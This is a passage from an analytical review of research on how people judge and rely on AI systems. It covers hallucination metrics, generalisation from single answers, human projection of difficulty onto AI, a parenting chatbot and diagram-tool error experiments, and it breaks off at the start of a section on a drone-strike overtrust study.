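An earlier round of the test shows how different the two figures can be. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 88%, while Grok 4 answered 39% correctly and had a rate of 64%. By the formula, the two models gave wrong answers to almost the same share of all questions, about 41% for Gemini 3 Pro and 39% for Grok 4. Despite its higher hallucination rate, Gemini 3 Pro was slightly more likely to be right when it gave an answer (56% against 50%).

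Someone who cannot check an answer needs to know how likely it is to be right. That depends on how many questions the model answers correctly and how often it gives a wrong answer instead of leaving a question unanswered. Suppose one model answers 65 of 100 questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 59% of the rest, while another answers 50 correctly and gives wrong answers to 4% of the rest. The first gives about 21 wrong answers and the second gives 2, so 76% of the first model's answers are right, compared with 96% of the second's. The second model gets fewer questions right and leaves 48 unanswered instead of 14, but a user who accepts all its answers will be misled far less often.

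A rank can also exaggerate small differences. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index only at its maximum effort setting, and that the top models tied at 62 one setting lower. Mowshowitz also considers GPT-6.2 Astra highly intelligent but poor at working out what users want, a weakness its rank would not reflect.

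Headline scores also depend on how the tester sets up the test. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, using special software around the model. With the benchmark's standard software, it scored 62.7%. Most users could not tell which figure was closer to what they would experience. A lawyer choosing a research tool may likewise have little information beyond the vendor's claims.

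News reports can introduce further errors. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called Gemini 4 Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate because it had the highest score on AA-Omniscience, 54 on a scale from −100 to 100. But that score rises with right answers as well as falling with wrong ones, so a model can come first by getting more answers right, even if its hallucination rate is higher. Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, nearly three times that of Gemini 4 Argon, Google's older and lower-ranked model.

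## Judging a model's general ability from one answer

Few people look up a chatbot's test scores before using it. They ask it a question and decide from the answer whether to trust it with something else. In the speed-dating experiments, this required little generalization because every question was of the same kind. A chatbot user might have to decide, after reading a good explanation of a tax rule, whether to ask about a drug's side effects.

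Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people judge a model's general ability from its answer to one question. They argue that these judgments can lead people to use a strong model for questions it gets wrong, so the stronger of two models may give worse results in practice.

### How a better model can do worse

Developers usually test a model on a fixed set of questions. Write f for the model, f(x) for its answer to question x, and t(x, f(x)) for the mark, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If p(x) is question x's share of the test, then

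accuracy on the test = Σ p(x) t(x, f(x))

where Σ means adding up over all questions. Suppose one model gets right everything that another gets right, and perhaps more. On this measure it can never score lower.

Outside a test, people choose the questions, and their choice depends on what they think the model can do. Vafa and colleagues therefore replace p(x) with h(x | f), which is question x's share of all the questions that people give to model f:

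accuracy in use = Σ h(x | f) t(x, f(x))

A stronger model answers more questions correctly, but switching to one may also lead people to give it questions it cannot answer.

In the researchers' example, two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The arithmetic model can do nothing else. The calculus model can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. Users notice the arithmetic model's limits and give it only arithmetic, so its accuracy in use is 100%. Users of the calculus model conclude that it can do mathematics in general and give it all three kinds of question. If the three kinds are equally common, its accuracy in use is

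⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × 1 = 67%

The calculus model does worse even though it gets right every question that the arithmetic model gets right.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a better model can be less accurate in use than a weaker one, as long as the better model gets at least one question wrong and the weaker one gets at least one right. If people asked the better model only a question it gets wrong, and the weaker model only a question it gets right, the accuracies in use would be 0% and 100%. The proof doesn't show that people actually choose this badly.

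Accuracy in use also doesn't reflect how many questions a model answers. With 100 questions of each kind, the arithmetic model gives 100 right answers, while the calculus model gives 200 right and 100 wrong. Which model is better for a user depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Someone drafting practice problems might accept 100 mistakes in exchange for 100 more right answers, but an engineer calculating loads would not.

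### What people infer from one answer

To predict which questions people will give a model, researchers need to know what people believe about it. Vafa and colleagues write b(x | f) for a person's belief, between 0 and 1, that model f will answer question x correctly. After the person sees the model's answer to another question, x′, the belief becomes b(x | x′, f). The human generalization function is the rule by which people make this revision. For example, someone's belief that a model will solve an algebra problem might rise from 60% to 75% after they see it answer a geometry question correctly, but stay at 60% after they see it answer a question about Japanese literature correctly.

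The researchers measured this function in an online survey, using 16,347 questions from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, on topics ranging from law and medicine to logic puzzles. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered another, and could then change their estimate. Each participant judged 15 pairs of questions. The survey did not name the models. It measured trust rather than reliance, because participants never had to decide whether to use an answer.

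When the researchers paired questions at random, most pairs didn't change people's beliefs. So they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would, and used more of those pairs in later stages. The final set of 18,972 judgements therefore contains more changes of belief than random pairs would have produced.

BERT learned to predict people's reactions fairly well. Given one pair that changed beliefs and one that did not, it ranked them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple formula based only on whether the first answer was right scored 60%, and GPT-4, given ten examples, scored 64%. People's inferences seem to follow regular patterns that depend on what the questions are about.

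Whether people change their beliefs about a model also depends on whether its first answer was right. Across 10,000 random pairs, the average chance of a change in belief predicted by BERT was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. The survey responses showed the same tendency. In one example, a right answer to a simple question about colours was unlikely to change what people expected on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to do so. This may be partly because people expect a model to struggle with whatever people find hard.

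Reacting more to errors is not necessarily a bias, because people who expect a model to be right learn more from an error than from another right answer. Someone who has seen a model get 8 of 10 questions right might put its success rate at 80%. Another right answer would raise that estimate to 82% (9 of 11), while a wrong one would lower it to 73% (8 of 11).

But some of the reaction may be specific to AI. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports four experiments in which people generalised more broadly from an AI system's error to other AI systems than from a person's error to other people. Participants apparently saw AI as inflexible and unable to learn from its mistakes.

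### When mistakes are costly

Vafa and colleagues then compared people's estimated beliefs with the actual performance of eight language models. Write y for the mark on a question (1 or 0), b for the belief that the model would get it right, and α for the weight given to wrong answers. The score for each belief is

score = y b + α (1 − y)(1 − b)

The score is the person's confidence in the model when the model is right, and their doubt multiplied by α when it is wrong.

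Each value of α corresponds to a level of caution. Imagine someone who must either use an answer or ignore it. Under the same scoring, using a right answer earns 1 and ignoring a wrong one earns α. Someone who believes that the answer has a chance b of being right can expect to earn b by using it and α(1 − b) by ignoring it. Using it is at least as good when

b ≥ α(1 − b), which rearranges to b ≥ α / (1 + α)

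If right and wrong answers count equally (α = 1), the person should use any answer that seems at least 50% likely to be right. If wrong answers count 9 times as much, the threshold is 90%, and if they count 99 times as much, it is 99%.

The table shows the results for four of the eight models. The researchers divided each score by the highest possible score, so a 1 would mean full confidence in every right answer and none in any wrong one. The number in brackets is each model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it.

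| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 95% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% and 90% thresholds but the worst at 99%, where the much smaller Alpaca came first. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence, because people see them do well and then expect too much. In MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* (2024), Rambachan said that models that are getting better "can almost trick people" into expecting success on related questions.

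The researchers give several examples of misplaced confidence in the largest Llama-2 model. In one, the model calculated an economic quantity correctly, which raised people's expectations for a basic arithmetic problem that it then got wrong. In another, it correctly tracked players swapping positions in a football match but failed on an almost identical puzzle.

### Weaknesses of the high-stakes result

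Alpaca leads GPT-4 by only 0.013 at the 99% threshold, whereas GPT-4 leads by 0.103 at 50%. The researchers based the scores on 500 random pairs of questions and gave no margins of error. At 99%, almost all the weight falls on questions that the model got wrong, so GPT-4's score depends on only some of the 500 pairs. A second scoring method also put GPT-4 first at 95% and last at 99%, but it estimated beliefs the same way, so it is not independent confirmation.

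The beliefs in this comparison were also predictions, because Vafa and colleagues did not ask people about these eight models. They used BERT to estimate how likely a belief was to change, then adjusted it using the average beliefs of survey participants who had seen right or wrong answers. BERT received the two questions and whether the first answer was right, but not the answer itself. The estimates leave out any effect of GPT-4's writing, which might have made people more confident than a clumsier answer from Alpaca.

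More seriously, the score can produce the same reversal even when nobody is overconfident. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and a weak one 40% of the time. Their users know these rates but cannot tell which answers are wrong, so they give each of the strong model's answers a 90% chance of being right and each of the weak model's answers a 40% chance.

| | Strong model | Weak model |
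|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 100 | 90 | 40 |
| Users' belief about each answer | 90% | 40% |
| Score at 50% threshold | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Score at 99% threshold | 0.17 | 0.60 |

Both groups of users are correct about their model's overall accuracy. The strong model scores lower at 99% because the score there depends almost entirely on how much users doubt wrong answers on average, and users have good reason to doubt the strong model less. Making 10 mistakes instead of 60 barely improves its score.

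The 99% score also penalises confidence too low for a cautious person to act on. GPT-4's score of 0.379 implies that people's estimated belief in its wrong answers averaged a little over 60%. Someone who required 99% confidence would not normally use an answer at that level of belief. The reversal therefore does not show that cautious users would accept more wrong answers from GPT-4 than from Alpaca, or even that they would overtrust it more.

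A smaller experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that people misjudge language models. Participants saw answers to chemistry and logic questions, some from people and some from language models, without knowing which were which. They then estimated whether the same person or model would get another question right. People succeeded more often than models when participants were confident of success, and failed more often than models when participants expected failure.

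Participants did not know where the answers came from, so their attitudes to AI cannot easily explain the difference. A simple gap in ability cannot easily explain it either, since the people who answered did better than the models when participants expected success and worse when they expected failure. One answer seems to have been a better guide to a person's other answers than to a model's. MIT's article presents this as a general finding, but the experiment covered only two subject areas and the human answers came from 15 people.

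### Evidence from newer models

The eight models are now old, and researchers do not seem to have repeated the high-stakes comparison on models from 2025 and 2026, though they have tested other parts of the argument.

A right answer can be less informative about a model than about a person. A teacher can learn a lot from a student's definition of a haiku, because people who can define one correctly can usually recognise one too. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis and colleagues (2025), including Vafa and Mullainathan, tested whether this holds for seven models, among them GPT-4o and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They asked each model to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them.

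The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But after a correct definition, they failed 40% of the tasks on producing examples and 40% of those on editing them. They also misclassified just over a quarter of the examples they had to judge, while random guessing would have misclassified half.

A model that had defined a concept and also classified several examples correctly was only modestly more likely to get ten further examples right than a model that had given one right answer. That is a demanding standard, since a model with a 90% chance on each example would get all ten right only about 35% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues also relied on their own judgement that someone who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, and did not test this by giving people the same tasks.

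The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* uses its title phrase to describe how AI does very well on some problems and fails on similar ones. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, offers a theory of how this affects users who know how good a system is overall but not how good it is on their own question. Gans compares the system's knowledge to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, with the longer ones less safe. The average span is 5 metres, but 80% of the distance across is on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

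Doubling the number of supports cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres. This makes the bridge safer, but the person still covers 80% of the distance on the longer spans. In this theory, a stronger model makes smaller errors but remains just as uneven. That follows from Gans's assumptions about how knowledge grows, not from measurements of real systems. The theory also gives no reason to expect worse results from a stronger model if people keep asking the same questions. Results would get worse only if people responded to the improvement by asking the model much riskier questions.

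*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) shows that people carry beliefs about an AI from one kind of task to another. In its experiment, 240 people worked with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks, in random order. The assistant was right 30% of the time at finding grammar errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten questions of each kind. For each one, they chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of getting the next one right.

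Participants who believed the AI was 10 percentage points more accurate at the end of one task believed it was about 3 points more accurate at the start of the next, or about 4 in a simpler analysis. Someone who finished the picture questions thinking the AI was 80% accurate would start the grammar task with a belief 9 to 13 points higher than someone who had finished at 50%. Participants were more likely to let the AI answer when they believed it was accurate, so a good impression from one task could lead to overreliance in another.

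Judging a model from one answer can also lead people to rely on it too little if they first see it do a task it is bad at. The economist Alex Imas warned in MIT's article that people who misjudge where a model will fail may see more mistakes and give up on it.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between tasks as irrational, which seems too strict. Participants knew they were using one assistant, and a system that is good at one task may well be better than average at others. They could not have known that the assistant's accuracy would vary so much. The experiment shows that people generalise across tasks, but not that they generalise more than their evidence justified.

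Rambachan suggested to MIT that people might get better at judging language models with experience. In the experiment, participants adjusted their beliefs in the right direction within each task, but only by about half the amount set by the researchers' statistical benchmark. In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), the same three researchers found that 67.3% of belief ratings did not change after feedback. This resembles the finding that most pairs of questions change no beliefs, although here the questions were all of the same kind. Some beliefs may have changed even though the ratings did not, since people may round their answers or not bother to move a slider by two points. The same caution applies to the survey by Vafa and colleagues.

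Test scores can be a poor guide to how well people do with a model, even when people do not choose the questions. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) gave people questions from one of the two collections that Vafa and colleagues had used and had them work out the answers in conversation with a language model. The model's accuracy when working alone failed to predict how accurate people were when using it. The conversation can therefore make results in use differ from test results, and studies of what people choose to ask need to account for the effects of both the choice of questions and the conversation.

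A model's failures can surprise users and still be predictable. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes a method that rates each task on 18 dimensions, such as how much attention or reasoning it requires, and builds a profile of the demands a model can handle. According to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which presents the method, such profiles could rank a question GPT-4o would get right above one it would get wrong about 83% of the time, even on unfamiliar benchmarks. The figure was 71% for the stronger reasoning model o1.

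A simpler method, which used a numerical summary of each question's content, scored 63% for GPT-3.5 but only 40% for GPT-4o, worse than guessing. A language model trained to make predictions from the questions' text scored 74% for GPT-4o. Similarity between questions may therefore be a poor guide to where a strong model will succeed, although people seem to rely on it when they generalise. Building a full profile requires a model's marked answers to many tasks, so someone who has seen only one answer would need another person to build it.

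## Judging AI by what people find hard

Few users will ever have such a profile, but nearly everyone has judged other people. A person who can solve a hard equation can almost certainly do simple sums, but the same is not always true of AI systems. ChatGPT passed an operations management course from a leading MBA programme but failed to count the letter r in "strawberry".

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, use the term human projection for the assumption that what is hard for people is also hard for AI. They worked out how it should affect people's beliefs about AI and their decisions to use it, then tested the theory with school maths problems and a chatbot for parents.

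### Ability and difficulty

The theory borrows from the way examiners judge students. Each student has one level of ability in a subject, written θ, and each question has one level of difficulty, written δ. The chance of a right answer, p(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. As questions get harder, weak students' success rates fall proportionally faster than strong students' rates. Dreyfuss and Raux call this the ability model.

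In this model, success on a hard question and failure on an easy one are the most telling results. Suppose that strong students get 90% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while weak students get 60% and 20% right. A teacher thinks a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the student then answers a hard question correctly,

chance that the student is strong = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%

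The table shows the same calculation for each possible result, and how likely the teacher should then think the student is to get another hard question right.

| What the teacher has seen | Chance that the student is strong | Chance of success on another hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 40% |
| Success on an easy question | 60% | 44% |
| Success on a hard question | 75% | 50% |
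| Failure on an easy question | 20% | 28% |
| Failure on a hard question | 33% | 33% |

The inequality in the paper's formal condition for failures is reversed. The version given here is consistent with the standard test models that Dreyfuss and Raux cite and with their conclusions.

Projection comes in when people apply this model to an AI. They can see how hard a question is for people, but not how hard it is for the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux assume that they mix the two:

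perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

Here λ is the degree of projection, from 0 to 1. If a question has a difficulty of 10 for people and 50 for the AI, someone with a λ of 0.75 estimates its difficulty for the AI as 20. Dreyfuss and Raux derive the formula by imagining a person who uses human difficulty as a first guess, then corrects it with unreliable information about the AI. The less reliable the information, the larger λ should be. Projection can therefore be a sensible response to ignorance, and they do not insist on calling it a bias.

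Judging an AI by what people find hard is misleading when the AI's accuracy doesn't depend on how hard people find a question. If an AI is right 80% of the time on both easy and hard questions, failing an easy question is no worse a sign than failing a hard one. Someone who judges the AI this way will still lose more confidence after it fails the easy question.

### What people expected of ChatGPT

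To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux needed questions of known difficulty. They took 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test, ranging from primary school to the end of secondary school. Adults recruited online tried to solve them, and the researchers defined each problem's difficulty as the percentage who got it wrong.

People were right 67% of the time, compared with 82% for ChatGPT 3.5, tested in August 2023. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, including those almost everyone could solve. Its accuracy fell by only about 0.1 percentage points for each extra point of human difficulty, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

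In the main experiment, each participant solved ten problems and estimated the chance that another solver had answered each one correctly. The other solver was a randomly chosen person for 222 participants and ChatGPT for 911. Neither group heard anything about the other kind of solver. Participants earned a bonus for accurate estimates.

| Participants' expectations | Random person | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
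| Average chance of success | 64% | 80% |
| Chance of success on the easiest problems | About 85% | About 90% |
| Chance of success on the hardest problems | About 30% | About 65% |
| Change for each extra point of difficulty | −0.66 points | −0.32 points |

On average, participants expected ChatGPT to score 80%, and it scored 82%. But they overtrusted it on easy problems and undertrusted it on hard ones, so the overtrust was greatest on problems most people could have checked themselves. That makes it less dangerous in principle, but people have little reason to check an answer when the question seems too easy to get wrong.

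As problems got harder, participants' expectations fell about half as steeply for ChatGPT as for people. This could mean that participants only partly projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT, or that they thought machines were better at maths and so less affected by difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux found some support for the second reading. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, expectations of people fell by 0.35 points for each point of difficulty, close to the figure for ChatGPT. However, selecting the most optimistic participants also selects those whose estimates stayed high on hard problems, which flattens the slope.

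Participants' estimates explained 39% of the variation in how well people did on each problem, but only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's results. The comparison exaggerates the difference because the human result for each problem was the share of about 40 test-takers who succeeded, which is much less noisy than ChatGPT's single right or wrong answer.

How hard people found a problem was a better guide to the performance of Google's Bard than to ChatGPT's. Bard did worse on harder problems, by about 0.3 points for each point of difficulty. Participants had expected almost exactly this slope from ChatGPT, although Bard was less accurate overall. How well human difficulty predicts an AI's performance therefore depends on the system, and users cannot easily tell how well it works for theirs.

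The researchers also tested how a single result changes people's expectations. Participants estimated the solver's chance of solving one of the ten hardest problems, learned whether the solver had succeeded on a different problem, and then revised their estimate. As the ability model predicts, ChatGPT's success on a hard problem raised expectations roughly 13 percentage points more than success on an easy one. Its failure on an easy problem lowered them about 5 points more than failure on a hard one.

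Failures on easy problems lowered participants' expectations more than failures on hard ones. This effect was smaller than the effect for successes, but it is better evidence for the model. Participants were always predicting performance on a hard problem, so they may have given more weight to a success on a hard problem simply because the two problems were alike. Similarity doesn't explain the result for failures, because it should have made failures on hard problems more damaging.

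Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that the ability model could also explain part of the human generalization function. People may generalize a result from maths to physics, but not to literature, because they think maths and physics draw on related abilities.

### Why projection leads to all or nothing

A person who assumes that tasks are as hard for an AI as they are for people may also make poor decisions about which ones to give it. Suppose a manager has equal numbers of easy and hard problems. People solve 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, and an AI solves 66% of both. The manager should give the hard problems to the AI and the easy ones to people.

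A manager who fully projects cannot keep to this arrangement. After giving the AI only hard problems, the manager sees it solve 66% of them, compared with 23% for people, and concludes that it has more ability. In the ability model, a solver with more ability is better at everything, so the manager gives the AI the easy problems too.

The AI solves 66% of the easy problems and people solve 78%, which should reveal the mistake. But the manager looks for the single level of ability that best fits all the results. In the simplest standard test model, this is the level that gives the right total. Out of 100 easy and 100 hard problems, the AI solves 132 and people solve 101. The level that gives a total of 132 implies about 90% success on easy problems and 42% on hard ones. The manager therefore believes the AI beats people at both, and keeps using it for everything.

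Dreyfuss and Raux analyse this as a Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which a person makes the choice that looks best given their beliefs, and those beliefs fit the results of that choice as well as the person's model of the world allows. They prove that for someone who fully projects, using AI for only one kind of task is never an equilibrium. Not using AI at all is always an equilibrium, because the person then sees no evidence against a low opinion of it. Using it for everything is an equilibrium if its overall results are good enough.

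The same manager can rely on AI too little at first and too much later. If the AI stays equally good at easy and hard problems as it improves, the manager should use it for hard problems once its success rate passes 23%. But the manager does not use it at all until the rate reaches about 50%, because people do better overall until then. Between 50% and 78%, the manager may use it for everything, although people are still better at the easy problems.

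This argument holds only if the manager never questions the ability model. A manager who expects 90% accuracy on easy problems and sees 66% on a hundred of them has strong evidence that something is wrong. Experiments are needed to find out whether people notice.

### Delegating sixty problems

Dreyfuss and Raux gave participants the same choice, with the success rates from the manager example. In each of 60 rounds, participants saw a maths problem, gave it to either a random person or an AI, and learned whether their choice had solved it. Half the problems were easy and half were hard, and a coloured border showed which. Participants then decided who would solve ten more problems of each kind, for a larger bonus.

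| Final decision | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | Total out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for hard, people for easy | 7.8 | 6.6 | 14.4 |
| AI for everything | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| People for everything | 7.8 | 2.3 | 10.1 |
| AI for easy, people for hard | 6.6 | 2.3 | 8.9 |

The researchers tried to change projection by presenting the AI in two ways, assuming that people project more onto a machine that seems human. Some participants saw "Morgan", an AI with a human-like logo and sample answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The others saw a "black box" with no name and no human features. The researchers did not measure projection directly.

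Among 117 participants, 34% of those with Morgan chose AI for everything, compared with 15% of those with the black box. The share who made the best choice was 55% with Morgan and 73% with the black box. Both differences were statistically significant, though the second was barely so.

These figures come from a second sample that the researchers had not planned. Raux (2024), in *Dynamic AI Adoption under Anthropomorphic Beliefs*, had registered a plan for 300 to 320 participants and predicted that more of them would use AI for everything when it seemed human. The first sample, of 309 people, confirmed this, but the black box did not lead more of them to the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux noticed that many had misjudged which problems were hard for people, so they ran the experiment again with the problems labeled "grade school" or "high school" level. More people again used AI for everything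 when it seemed human, but the black box improved decisions only in this second, smaller sample.

Most participants did not behave like the manager. In theory, someone who fully projects never settles on the best split, but more than half chose it even with Morgan. This is consistent with the theory if only some people fully project.

Participants' beliefs after the 60 rounds raise a harder problem for it.

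| Average belief about success | With Morgan | With the black box | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI on easy problems | 71% | 61% | 66% |
| AI on hard problems | 70% | 65% | 66% |
| People on easy problems | 72% | 69% | 78% |
| People on hard problems | 48% | 42% | 23% |

If people had judged the AI entirely by what people find hard, they would have believed it was right on about 90% of easy problems and 42% of hard ones. The average participant with Morgan instead learned that it was about equally good at both. These participants used Morgan too much on easy problems, perhaps because they slightly overestimated it and underestimated people, which made the two seem equally good. Participants with the black box thought people were 8 points better than the AI at easy problems, which gave them a clearer reason to split the work.

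A higher general opinion of Morgan could therefore explain much of the result without any projection of difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux checked whether participants' opinions at the start could account for the result, and the effect stayed at about 20 percentage points. But they did not report the same check for opinions at the end, when participants made their decision. They also point out that participants who rated Morgan highly on easy problems tended to rate it highly on hard ones, and this link was weaker for the black box. This pattern fits projection, but people who like a product may also rate it highly on everything.

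Using AI for everything lowered participants' scores by only 1.2 right answers out of 20, so the experiment captured a form of overreliance with fairly small consequences. Refusing to use it at all would have lowered their scores by 4.3. Raux had planned a mirror experiment on that mistake if time and money allowed, but the paper does not report one.

### Useless answers about parenting

In a different experiment, people did turn away from an AI. ParentData, a website founded by the economist Emily Oster, offers a chatbot called Dewey that answers questions about pregnancy and young children. Dewey compares a user's question with a list of prepared ones and shows the answer to the closest match. People have checked the answers in advance, so Dewey's mistakes are usually sound answers to the wrong question.

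Dewey's measure of closeness differs from a person's. Dreyfuss and Raux found two real conversations in which parents had asked Dewey which car seat was best. One parent was told that the back seat is the safest place to install a car seat, and the other got an answer about brands of baby food. Neither answer helped, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake.

The researchers collected five pairs of exchanges in which two users had asked the same thing in different words and received useless answers. One group of parents rated how useful each answer was, and another estimated the chance that a reasonable person would misunderstand the question in the same way. The two answers in each pair had the same median usefulness rating, but the estimates differed.

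In the main experiment, 905 parents, expectant parents and people trying to conceive each read five conversations. The first three contained good answers and were the same for everyone. The last two contained mistakes, and each participant was randomly assigned to see either reasonable or unreasonable ones.

Both groups lost confidence after the mistakes, but unreasonable mistakes lowered people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than reasonable ones did, and lowered trust by 75% more. After one mistake, the two groups' estimates of Dewey's chance of answering a random question correctly were about 14 percentage points apart.

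The kind of mistake participants saw also affected their behaviour. At the end, they could choose a link to either Dewey or a collection of parenting articles. Dewey was chosen by 49% of those who had seen reasonable mistakes and 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second asked Dewey a question, which is only about 15 people and 6 people.

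Both answers in each pair were useless, but the unreasonable one had a slightly lower average usefulness rating in all five pairs, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale across the pairs. This difference probably does not explain the loss of confidence, which was just as large after the researchers adjusted for usefulness.

Parents rated most of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that people who gave up on it after an odd mistake were judging it by the wrong standard. They relied on Dewey too little because they judged its mistake as if a person had made it, and the same assumption could make someone overtrust an AI on easy problems.

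That conclusion is reasonable but not certain. The researchers did not test whether odd mistakes were a sign of lower accuracy. If Dewey made them mainly on topics missing from its list, for example, an odd answer would be a useful warning about that topic. Parents who chose good articles over a chatbot were also not obviously making a mistake.

Human raters help to train chatbots by scoring their answers. In *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (Zaino, 2025), an interview for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Raux suggested that developers should give more weight in this training to mistakes that do more damage to trust.

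The value of such training depends on what it changes. If it stopped a chatbot from failing at things people find easy, how hard people find a task would become a better guide to whether the chatbot gets it right. But if the training only made the chatbot's mistakes look more reasonable, people would trust it more without getting better answers. They might also miss more of its mistakes, which are easy to spot when, for example, a parent asks about car seats and gets an answer about baby food.

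### Errors on simple and complex diagrams

If people expect AI to struggle with the same tasks humans do, an AI that fails at easy tasks should lose more users than one that fails equally often at hard tasks. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 American adults and an AI tool that drew diagrams from written instructions.

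Each participant first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, from a simple row of three boxes to more complex arrangements of seven. The researchers made it fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants earned money for predicting each result, and saw a summary afterwards.

They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves on eight new diagrams. Each successful diagram earned 50 cents. For each diagram, the computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what they think the chance is worth. Someone who cared only about the average payoff and expected to succeed half the time would bid 25 cents.

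Participants bid less after seeing more mistakes, averaging 27 cents after one, 24 after three and 21 after five. At face value, these bids imply expected success rates of 54%, 48% and 42%, although the tool had succeeded 90%, 70% and 50% of the time. Participants may have been cautious because they had to write their own instructions, whereas the demonstrations used someone else's.

The difficulty of the failed tasks made little difference to bids. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Given the experiment's precision, a true gap of more than 3 or 4 cents is unlikely. But difficulty could still matter about as much as two extra mistakes, which lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents.

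The study therefore does not support the prediction that failures on easy tasks reduce reliance more. It is weaker evidence against the ability model itself, because participants who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams also saw it succeed on all the complex ones. Under the ability model, those successes are strong evidence of ability.

In the teacher example, a student who answers one easy and one hard question and gets only one right has a 43% chance of being strong, whichever question the student failed. More generally, in the simplest standard test model, only the total number of right answers matters when everyone answers the same questions. Under that model, Anthis and colleagues should have found no difference. Dreyfuss and Raux, however, showed people a single result on a maths problem, or changed only the mistakes in the parenting conversations, so nothing offset the effect of an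 easy failure.

The contrast in difficulty may also have been too small. Most people could draw seven connected boxes, whereas many cannot solve a maths problem from the end of secondary school. Averaging the bids for all eight diagrams could have hidden another effect. Someone who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams might have bid less for those and more for complex ones, leaving the average unchanged.

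Seeing AI fail at easy tasks seemed to affect people's opinions. Participants who saw these failures became slightly less positive about how useful AI is in general than those who saw it fail at hard tasks. In an earlier experiment that Anthis and colleagues cite, people also thought a model was less accurate when it made mistakes on tasks described as easy. Easy failures may lower trust more than they lower reliance.

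Failures on simple diagrams may matter more to people who know little about AI. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about it, those who saw five failures on simple diagrams bid significantly less than those who saw five on complex ones. There was no significant difference among participants who read or watched such material moderately or frequently. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the effect appeared only in the groups that saw five failures, so it needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

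Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an AI that fails in unfamiliar ways if they can see the pattern. A calculator is nothing like a person, but people rely on it because they know what it can do. In this experiment both patterns were easy to spot, because the failures were all at one end of the scale. The researchers propose repeating the experiment with failures that occur at random or depend on something inconspicuous, such as an unusual character in a label. They expect people would then rely on the tool less, even if it failed no more often.

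## Random advice from robots in simulated drone strikes

People who watched the diagram tool could see which diagrams had failed, but many decisions have to be made before anyone knows whether the advice was good, such as a paramedic's choice of which casualty to treat first. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied how people respond to advice they can't check, using robots whose advice was random.

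### Twelve targets

Participants imagined flying an armed drone over 12 destinations. At each one they saw eight aerial photographs in succession, for 0.65 seconds each. Four carried a tick, which marked enemies, and four carried a tilde (~), which marked civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried.

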